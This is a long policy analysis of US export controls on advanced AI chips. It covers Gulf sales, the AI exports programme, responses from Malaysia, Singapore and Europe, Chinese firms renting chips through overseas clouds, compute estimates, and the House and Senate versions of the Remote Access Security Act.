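| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |

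The Commerce Department authorised the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Microsoft's figures look larger because they are in A100-equivalents, and the A100 is an older chip with about a third of an H100's performance on the TPP scale. Its new licences, issued in September 2025, would cover about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

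Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents are the clearest example of chips being delivered. American law keeps licence applications largely confidential, so the public usually learns about an approval only when the company or the government announces it. A licence only permits a sale, and the buyer may take months to receive the chips and connect them to power.

The security terms are also only partly public. The UAE agreed to align its national-security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and given up its Chinese investments around the time of a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, which came with an assurance agreement backed by both governments. When it approved the 2025 sales, the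 Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they match those of the 2024 programme.

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf states have money and energy to spare and will build large data centres whether or not they can buy American chips. They say the United States keeps some influence if the chips are American and American companies run most of them. Critics worry about both countries' ties to China and about putting so much computing power where a foreign government controls the land and electricity. They also point out that chips sent to the Gulf are unavailable to American data centres.

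The last objection depends on what limits data centre construction in the United States. Exports slow American developers down if they are short of chips, but if they are waiting years for a grid connection, as in northern Virginia, some of the exported chips would have sat unused at home.

### The American AI exports programme

The United States negotiated each Gulf agreement separately. President Trump tried to create a more standard offer with Executive Order 14320 of July 2025. He directed the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications.

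Each proposal must name its target countries and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government can then select it as a priority package and support it with diplomacy, loans, loan guarantees and other finance. In October 2025 the department asked industry how the scheme should work, including what a package ought to contain.

The order sets no target for chips or megawatts, and reserves no share of a foreign data centre for American operators. It also leaves the licensing rules unchanged. A consortium that wins support for a project in Jakarta would still have to comply with the November 2026 rule, and might need a chip licence if an Indonesian company were the buyer. Selection gives the consortium a government sponsor, which could help with a licence application.

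A foreign customer that buys a complete American package may be easier to supervise than one that buys only the chips, because an American cloud company could run the servers and keep the usage records. For the same reason, a host government may see the package as a loss of control.

### How host countries have responded

Malaysia is an example of a host country that cooperates with American chip controls without adopting all of them. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The requirement took effect immediately, at a time when the US government was reportedly considering new restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

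The permit applies to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. A data centre in Johor that rents its chips to a Chinese company does not need this permit, because the chips stay in the country. Malaysia's rule therefore helps against smuggling but does not restrict remote access. The United States still put Malaysia on its list sixteen months later.

Malaysia told data centres that they had to comply with the November 2026 rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Open defiance would be expensive for the country, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Analysts told CNA that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry down.

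Singapore's government said in 2025 that it was not required to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expected companies to take account of them and would not let anyone use Singapore to evade them. That year, prosecutors charged three men under the country's fraud law over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, alleging that the men had lied to suppliers about where the servers would go. Singapore was reviewing the new American rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

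European governments objected more openly to the Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to seventeen EU members and exempted the other ten. Poland protested at being treated differently from Germany. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to make the sales easier once those requirements were in place.

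These governments have a reasonable complaint about jurisdiction. An American agency can decide which customers a Malaysian company may serve from a building in Malaysia, and Malaysian voters have no say. The American reply is that nobody has to buy American chips, and that a seller of sensitive technology may set terms. This reply is stronger when a buyer accepts the terms beforehand, as under the VEU programme, than when BIS adds a restriction after the data centre has opened.

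Saudi Arabia has considered voluntarily giving up some jurisdiction. A draft law published in April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law, an arrangement often called a data embassy. This could reassure customers who worry about Saudi access to their data, but American chip licences would still apply.

### Buyer, building and remote user

Announcements of chip deals often say that the US government has "approved" a data centre. The approval may cover the company buying the chips, the building that will hold them, or the people who will use them over the internet. The table compares the main arrangements.

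| Arrangement | The buyer | The building | The remote users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre VEU programme of 2024 | A committee vets the company | Approval covers named sites, which inspectors can visit | The operator reports its customers; BIS can make it exclude some |
| Universal VEU under the Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | One approval covers the company in many countries | No approval for each site | No approval for each customer |
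| November 2026 rule, licences for five countries | Needs a licence unless it is American-owned | No separate approval | No separate approval |
| November 2026 rule, control on data centres | Applies to any buyer | Applies in any country | Requires a licence if companies based in China and similar countries get too much compute |
| G42 and Humain licences | Approved by name | Full terms not public | Full terms not public |
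| Malaysia's 2025 permit | No check | No check | No check |

Chips for a data centre abroad can need an American licence because of who will use them, even when the buyer is exempt and the site needs no review. Suppose an American cloud company opens a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and rents part of it to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The cloud company is exempt from the licence requirement for Malaysia, and no American official has to review the building. The subsidiary's use can still trigger a separate control on data centres, which begins at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents. If the subsidiary is the site's only Chinese-owned customer, a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send the chips when the subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s, but not when it rents 500.

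A trustworthy buyer can therefore have customers that the government would have refused. Even the January 2026 BIS rule on H200 chips, published in the Federal Register, which allows sales to China itself, requires buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users.

One difficulty in checking users is deciding whom to count as Chinese. Under the November rule, this depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Malaysian engineer in the Kuala Lumpur office of a Chinese company therefore counts towards the threshold, but a Chinese engineer at a Malaysian bank does not.

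## Renting restricted chips over the internet under present law

In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Tencent could legally rent the chips without an American licence, as Tan explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). It would have needed a licence to buy them, and BIS refuses such applications by default.

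The November 2026 rule on remote access makes it much harder for a data centre to get chips for a deal of this size. But renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. BIS took that view in three letters it sent between 2009 and 2014, years before it restricted any AI chips.

### Three letters on cloud computing

The letters are advisory opinions, in which BIS explains how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to one company's circumstances. The first answered a company that had asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) said this was a service outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer receives only the results of the computing it runs.

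The company had also asked whether it was responsible for those results, which can be sensitive too. Under the regulations, an exporter is someone in the United States who has the authority to send the item abroad and gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from downloading the results, so the provider is not normally the exporter. But a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, so some exports have no exporter. On this reasoning, if a foreign company trained a model on American servers and downloaded the weights, the cloud provider would not count as having exported them.

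BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. But a provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider could need a licence even without proof. Sending a customer non-public software or instructions could also be an export.

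The letter also dealt with computers exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS said the bar still applied if the owner rented the machine out, but not in a cloud where nobody could tell which machine a person was using. The chip rules of 2026 likewise put conditions on the hardware to control who rents it.

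In the second letter, from January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licence for foreign administrators who could see its customers' controlled files, because the provider was not the exporter of those files. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, found this hard to reconcile with the idea of a deemed export, and pointed out that it seemed to leave the customer responsible for what the provider's staff could see. The exemption covered only customers' content, and DeButts (2014) notes that access to other controlled technology could still require a licence.

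The third letter extended the reasoning to finished programs that customers use on a provider's server without downloading them. A foreign customer sends in data and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software", according to BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). This applied even to foreign governments using restricted encryption software. BIS said the arrangement might still involve an export of technology.

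Latham & Watkins cautions that all three opinions depend on their facts and that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The opinions made sense when the aim was to protect a program or a design, because a customer who never received a copy could not study it or pass it on. But BIS restricts AI chips because of what they can compute, and a customer who rents a chip can use that computing power without receiving the chip. This gap became important after October 2022, when BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but generally left Chinese companies free to use the same chips remotely.

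### Renting in a third country and in the United States

A Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a third country, such as Malaysia, or in the United States. BIS has more power over the chips in Malaysia, because someone had to export them there and BIS could have attached conditions to the export licence. Tan argues that BIS had this authority for years but chose not to use it, probably because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

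If a cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, nothing is exported, so there is no export licence to which the government could attach conditions. This is true even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House, would cover both cases by letting BIS require licences for remote access.

Most of the known cases are in third countries. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States as well, but prefer to go elsewhere because American agencies can more easily gather intelligence at home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. There are no public figures to test this. When the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served firms with headquarters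 in China, none would tell it, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

The November rule covers chips going to data centres abroad, so it appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in the United States. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to do this. Renting there would give American intelligence a better view of a company's work, which might deter Tencent more than a small start-up.

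### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

Some remote use already needed a licence before November 2026. On 13 May 2025, the day it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS updated its old advisory opinions. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that a licence may be necessary when AI models are trained for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo and someone knows that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

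The warning applies to suppliers that ship chips to a cloud provider for this kind of training. It also applies to providers that already have the chips, because BIS treats a change of use or user abroad as a transfer, and to any American person or company that supports the training. Support by Americans is covered even if no chip crosses a border, so the warning can apply to a data centre in Virginia as well as one in Johor.

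The policy covers training a model but does not mention running a finished one. It also depends on knowledge of a military or weapons purpose, so a provider could still rent chips to a Chinese company that is training a shopping assistant.

A provider cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions, because BIS forbids companies to "self-blind". The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the statement puts cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training military models, which could allow BIS to treat a provider as having known about the training. It is therefore much less safe to rely on the 2009 advice that a provider need not ask about nationality.

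BIS also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A Malaysian cloud company might fear this more than a fine, since being listed could cut off its supply of chips.

### Remote users of chips sold to China

The January 2026 rule on H200 chips deals with remote use in China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export chips up to roughly the H200's level case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B200 is too powerful to qualify, since it has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, which would put its TPP near 39,500.

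The buyer may be a cloud company that will rent the chips out, so the exporter has to find out about the buyer's customers. It must confirm that no military user, military-intelligence user or company on the Entity List will get remote access. It must also send BIS a description of how the buyer checks its customers and a list of any intended infrastructure as a service (IaaS) customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

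The rule also covers what customers make with the chips. A buyer that provides IaaS must not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also must not give barred users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider was generally not responsible for what its customers took from its service.

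These terms are strict, but they depend on a Chinese company being honest about who its customers are. BIS says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but this will probably be harder in China than in Singapore.

Until November, a Chinese company could avoid the restrictions on buying chips by renting them abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) says that licences for H200s reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips, while there was no limit on renting more powerful Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

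### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company also needs a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in another country. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The Diffusion Rule later moved it into the new worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing that scheme, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covered servers and other products containing the chips.

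The guidance makes an exception for existing data centres. "Until further notice", it does not require "bona fide" operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The exception spares them a sudden shutdown, but BIS can withdraw it at any time.

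BIS did not mention renting in the guidance. The table shows what this meant in June 2026 for a Chinese company that wanted 2,000 chips and had no known link to weapons or military intelligence.

| What the company wanted to do | Was a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| Buy B200s for a data centre in Shanghai | Yes, and BIS presumed it would refuse |
| Buy H200s for the same data centre | Yes, but BIS decided case by case and required checks on remote users |
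| Have its Singapore subsidiary buy H200s for a data centre in Johor | Yes, and BIS presumed it would refuse |
| Rent B200s in Johor from a Malaysian company | No |
| Rent B200s in Virginia from an American company | No |

The company had a better chance of buying H200s for Shanghai than for Johor, but in Johor it could legally rent more powerful chips. The rules therefore gave Chinese companies a good reason to expand abroad by renting. The November rule changed the legal status of the Malaysian rental, because 2,000 B200s equal about 5,000 H100-equivalents, far above the rule's threshold of about 760.

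### Known rentals

The best-documented small case is INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too little to train a new one. That may be right for the largest models, but Arcee trained a new model, Trinity Large, on 2,048 chips of the same generation.

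If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, INF Tech's cluster is equivalent to about 5,750 H100s and Tencent's Japanese deal to 37,500. Both are well above the threshold in the November rule, and Tencent's is almost 50 times the threshold.

According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years, so a contract from 2025 could run until 2030 or later.

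### From August to November 2026

Renting attracted much more attention in the summer. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 exposed the gap in the controls. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes how Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were meanwhile expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

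Nvidia reportedly acted before the government did, telling foreign cloud providers in early November to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, calls it a quota for non-Chinese business and reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million. If the limit was on revenue, a provider could still have earned almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

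Days later, Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said the companies expected tighter American restrictions after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The new rule took effect a week after that report.

The rule allows smaller rentals and appears not to cover data centres in the United States. News coverage that described it as the end of the practice, such as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*, therefore overstated its reach. But companies may go further than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing a CNBC report, says that by 26 November sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, that they would get none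 if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. A total ban would make sense for a cautious seller, which would otherwise have to work out how much compute each neocloud's Chinese customers were using. Such a ban could also deny a Chinese company wanting 50 chips access that the rule still allows.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

In the spring of 2026, two estimates put the total at about 670,000 and about 1 million H100-equivalents. Both are indirect, because cloud companies don't publish the figures.

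King estimated upper and lower limits on how much computing power Chinese companies rented. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies with no cloud business left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that leading American AI developers use left 11 million, of which King considered about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies almost certainly rented far less than that. The lower limit of 670,000 is based on reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

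ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks values at random from a plausible range for each unknown and repeats the calculation many times. The inputs covered ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia, and data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. ChinaTalk then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is hard to check, but leaving it out would assume that journalists had found every rental.

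The two sources also compare renting with different totals for the compute China has at home. King says 670,000 would add "over 60%", which implies a base of no more than about 1.1 million (670,000 ÷ 0.6). ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 bought legally, 452,000 smuggled in and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers.

| | King | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute, in H100-equivalents | 670,000 | 1,026,000 |
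| Compute in China | About 1.1 million (implied) | About 1.8 million |
| How much renting adds | Over 60% | About 56% |
| How much it would add to the other source's base | About 37% | Over 90% |

The percentages look similar only because ChinaTalk's figures are higher for both rented and domestic compute. Smuggling probably accounts for much of the difference between the bases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies a base of about 1.2 million without smuggled chips, close to King's. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is higher, at 660,000, which brings the total to almost 1.9 million. Renting adds between 36 and 55 per cent to that base.

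It would therefore be better to say that renting adds between a third and a half to the compute Chinese companies have at home, with a lot of uncertainty on both sides. INF Tech and Tencent together account for only about 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate, so most of the total depends on a few very large projects and on guesses about unknown ones.

ChinaTalk puts China's total compute, including what it rents, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches the same number from demand, by estimating that China's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assuming that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are busy at any time. This match is weak support for the rental figure. The result depends heavily on the assumed share, since 10 per cent would give 5.6 million and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. The demand-based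 method also estimates the chips China has bought, while the first total includes a million that it rents.

The usefulness of the rented chips is also disputed. ChinaTalk suggests that long-distance delays would prevent Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. But the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with one another, usually within one site, so the distance to Beijing should matter much less. Alibaba's and ByteDance's reported training runs in South-East Asia are also evidence against ChinaTalk's claim.

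Both estimates were out of date by the autumn. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) tracks one campus in Johor, which grew from about 282,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 to an estimated 584,000 in October, a figure partly projected from the state of the buildings in April. The campus would amount to more than half of ChinaTalk's total if Chinese companies rented all of it. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no tenants.

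## Proposals to treat remote access as an export

BIS has held since 2009 that renting out a chip over the internet is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, would add "remote access" to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that the law already covers. BIS could then require a licence for using a chip remotely, even if the chip never moved.

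The present rules already treat one kind of remote access as an export. According to Latham & Watkins, a company can often store emails containing controlled technology on a foreign server without a licence, but giving someone abroad the means to read them is an export. A customer who rents a chip, however, gets only its computing power, which the bill would let BIS control.

### Two versions of the bill

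In the U.S. Congress, a 2024 bill, H.R. 8152, would have extended export controls to the remote use of any item on the Commerce Control List if that use might pose a serious risk. According to the law firm Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, one stated aim was to stop Chinese customers from using American chips to develop large language models for purposes such as modernising China's military. The House passed the bill, but it stalled in the Senate.

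Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican who calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, then sponsored a broader version, H.R. 2683. On 12 January 2026 he moved to pass it under suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), which requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

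U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is the version the House passed, and U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is the Senate bill.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access? | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| From where? | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but only from outside the United States |
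| To which items? | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Through which services? | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| With what state of mind? | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | No wording |
| How much risk? | The use "could pose a serious risk" | The use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| For how long? | No expiry date | Ten years |

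The Senate's list of people covers Hong Kong and Macau, and any company that is located in one of the four countries or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It also includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of those governments. That could be read to cover a Chinese citizen living in Amsterdam, though the senators may have meant only people living in China.

The difference in items is large because most ordinary commercial goods and software are under American export jurisdiction but not on the Commerce Control List. The House text could apply to a foreign company using office software on an ordinary American server, if the Commerce Department found that this use posed a serious risk.

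The House bill does not make clear whose state of mind matters. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which seems to refer to the user and not the cloud provider. On that reading, if a Shanghai company rented chips through a shell company, its use would count because it acted on purpose, even if the provider had made careful checks. A court might instead apply the words to the provider and so protect one that had taken reasonable care. The Senate bill has no such wording and would leave the existing rules in place. Under those rules, BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving fault, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. The House added a sentence to keep that criminal standard.

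The Senate's test for risk could cause BIS more trouble. "Has demonstrated" suggests that the department must point to something that has already happened, while "could pose" allows it to act on a forecast. The senators' examples include surveillance that undermines human rights, tools for offensive cyber operations, and the training of AI models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The examples are not exhaustive, but a BIS lawyer would probably want evidence of something similar.

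Neither version appears to cover a Chinese company's California subsidiary that rents chips in Virginia and whose staff use them from California. The Senate text does not apply because nobody is connecting from abroad. The House text probably does not apply because American law generally doesn't count a company organised in the United States as a foreign person. Both could apply if engineers in Shanghai logged in through the subsidiary's account.

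### A power for BIS

Neither version would ban anything by itself, so enacting the bill would not change the legal status of Tencent's contract for 15,000 chips in Japan. Before anyone needed a licence, the Commerce Department would have to find a serious risk, tell Congress what rules it planned, and issue regulations stating which customers and services they covered. BIS could then grant or refuse individual licences.

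Under the proposed Remote Access Security Act, if a Chinese company wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips abroad, the Commerce Department "can require a license" after finding a risk, according to Senator Dave McCormick's office (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

Congress would have little control over how BIS used the power. The House text requires the Commerce Department to consult two committees but states that it does not need their approval. The Senate text also requires a public report within a year and requires the department to tell Congress how any new rules might affect American cloud companies' ability to compete.

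Cloud companies worry about the change even without a ban. Their compliance systems rest on a nearly twenty-year-old understanding that selling computing power is not an export, and the bill could significantly disrupt those systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

In November, BIS used its chip licences to restrict rentals of American chips abroad. Supporters of the bill, including Senator McCormick in December and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) in June, were therefore too broad in saying that BIS has no authority to require a licence when a foreign customer trains a model on American chips. The bill would let BIS also control rentals in the United States and rentals abroad that are too small for the November rule. BIS could then regulate the cloud service directly, instead of through the hardware.

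### Four cases

Suppose a Shanghai company wants to use 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. It might rent the bare machines or use a managed platform on which the provider supplies the operating system and training software. The table shows whether BIS could require a licence under each text, assuming the Commerce Department has made the necessary finding of risk. The last column adds a change proposed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

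| Case | House text | Senate text | Senate text with the IAPS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company rents bare machines in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company fine-tunes a model on a managed platform there | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its engineer in Shanghai puts questions to an American hosted model | Probably | No | Probably not |
| A Dutch hospital rents the same bare machines | Yes | No | No |

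Both bills cover the bare machines, as does the November rule at this size. The new power would matter more if the company wanted only 200 chips or if the machines were in Virginia.

The main weakness of the Senate text is that BIS could not require a licence for use of the managed platform, because the provider runs the operating system. The company could still use the same chips for the same number of hours to produce much the same model. A provider could also take an existing customer outside the law by installing more of the software itself.

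IAPS would close this gap by adding platform as a service (PaaS) to the definition. Its proposed wording covers managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The definition would still be limited to items on the Commerce Control List, so that BIS would not gain power over ordinary business software.

The word "operate" would need a careful definition. A company that loads an open-weight model onto a managed platform and runs it there is clearly operating a model. An engineer who types questions into a chatbot is using a finished program, or software as a service (SaaS), which IAPS's proposal excludes. BIS would have to decide whether a company that sends a hosted model millions of automated requests a day, perhaps after fine-tuning it, is operating the model or using SaaS.

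The House text probably also covers the engineer. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, and IAPS both interpret it as applying to SaaS. The engineer uses the provider's chips over a network connection, which may be enough for the bill to apply. The House may therefore have voted to let the government control access to American AI models, in a bill that its supporters promoted mainly as a control on chips. The question became more urgent after the government restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models in 2026 under rules that were poorly suited to them. IAPS suggests that Congress could deliberately include SaaS and specify what BIS may and may not do with it.

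The House text would not immediately restrict the Dutch hospital. BIS would first have to decide that the use of the chips could pose a serious risk, and it has no obvious reason to restrict a hospital in an allied country. But the text leaves that decision to BIS, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted the Netherlands but not Poland from its chip caps, shows that BIS may treat friendly countries differently from one another. The Senate text would protect hospitals in both countries unless their ultimate owner was, for example, a Chinese company.

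The best scope is probably closer to the Senate's than the House's, but with platforms added. The House text covers every case that worries its supporters, but also nearly every other case. The Senate text can be evaded by changing who installs the software.

### Does rented compute replace owned chips?

The case for controlling remote access depends on three claims: rented compute can substitute for owned chips, it matters for military or frontier AI, and denying access to it would work. If all three are true, it makes little sense to refuse to sell a chip to a company that can use the same chip over the internet.

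There is good evidence that rented chips can substitute for owned ones in training. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models on rented chips, and renting adds substantially to the compute that Chinese companies have at home. Tan considers the cloud more than sufficient for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. It is a poor substitute for local chips in uses that cannot depend on a distant data centre, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions. But an army could have a model trained on rented chips, download the weights and run them on Chinese hardware.

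One objection is that individual rentals are often too small to matter. The usual example is INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia, but Tencent's deal is more than six times as large. Small rentals can also add up. The November rule's threshold applies to the compute each data centre provides to Chinese-owned companies, so one such company could rent 700 H100-equivalents at each of ten sites, 7,000 in total, without crossing the threshold anywhere if the sites had no other Chinese-owned customers. That would be more than INF Tech had, although training a single model across ten sites would be slower and much harder.

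BIS could use the new power to set a limit for each customer instead. Tan suggests, as a compromise, that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters big enough to train a frontier model. This would spare small customers, but only if BIS could tell when several of them were the same company.

### Does it matter for military or frontier AI?

Supporters point out that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips for automated targeting projects. This shows that the chips have military uses but doesn't show how Chinese customers are using them. BIS can already require a licence when someone knows that a model is for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

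The bill would therefore matter most for customers with no known military purpose. The argument for restricting them is that an intelligence agency could later use a general-purpose model that now serves a bank, and an American cloud provider has no good way to find out. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify restricting almost any large training run by a Chinese company.

Supporters also argue that Chinese developers who can rent American chips may match American models sooner and at lower cost, which would hurt the companies that spent billions developing them. Nvidia, by contrast, argues that access keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. The supporters' commercial argument may be sound, but it is a weak basis for using this power, because both texts require a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and lost sales do not obviously qualify.

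A more difficult objection is that American intelligence agencies would no longer see what Chinese companies do on American clouds. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though Tan notes that they could. Nobody outside the government can say how valuable this information is.

This objection is strongest for data centres in the United States and weaker for the known cases in Asia. Tencent rented from a Japanese provider, over which American agencies have less legal power. A Chinese laboratory doing sensitive work would also have good reason to avoid American servers, so the agencies would probably learn most about the customers they were least worried about. BIS could keep some of this access by granting licences on condition that providers report what their customers are doing.

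### Would denial work?

Tan cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that enforcing hardware controls already stretches BIS. Cloud providers would have to do most of the checking, and they can struggle to identify a customer who uses a shell company and a false location. A control that caught half of the rentals would still reduce the supply of compute, but the customers it missed would tend to be those who had tried hardest to hide.

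Some opponents expect, as opponents of the Diffusion Rule did, that foreign data centres will switch to Chinese chips. China has few to export at present, so this should not happen quickly. But Tan cites a forecast that South-East Asia's market for rented data-centre space will grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. By then Chinese suppliers may have more chips to sell, and operators that have built their software and training around Huawei may not want to switch back.

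Beijing already presses Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, and it responded coolly to the American offer of H200s, which complicates the argument. Supporters of control think remote access partly explains this, because China has less need to buy weaker American chips when its companies can rent the best ones. If they are right, ending the rentals would make American chip licences more valuable in negotiations.

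Another objection is about timing. Tan describes cloud controls as something the United States could impose quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once, since Chinese companies would then stop relying on American clouds. This is a good argument against a ban today but a weaker one against the bill, because a government that wants to hold the controls in reserve needs the legal authority to use them. That authority could also be a useful threat even if the controls were never used.

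Waiting also has a drawback, because Chinese customers keep every model they train before a cut-off. Closing an account does not delete weights they have already downloaded. In any case, the November rule has already partly cut off access to data centres abroad.

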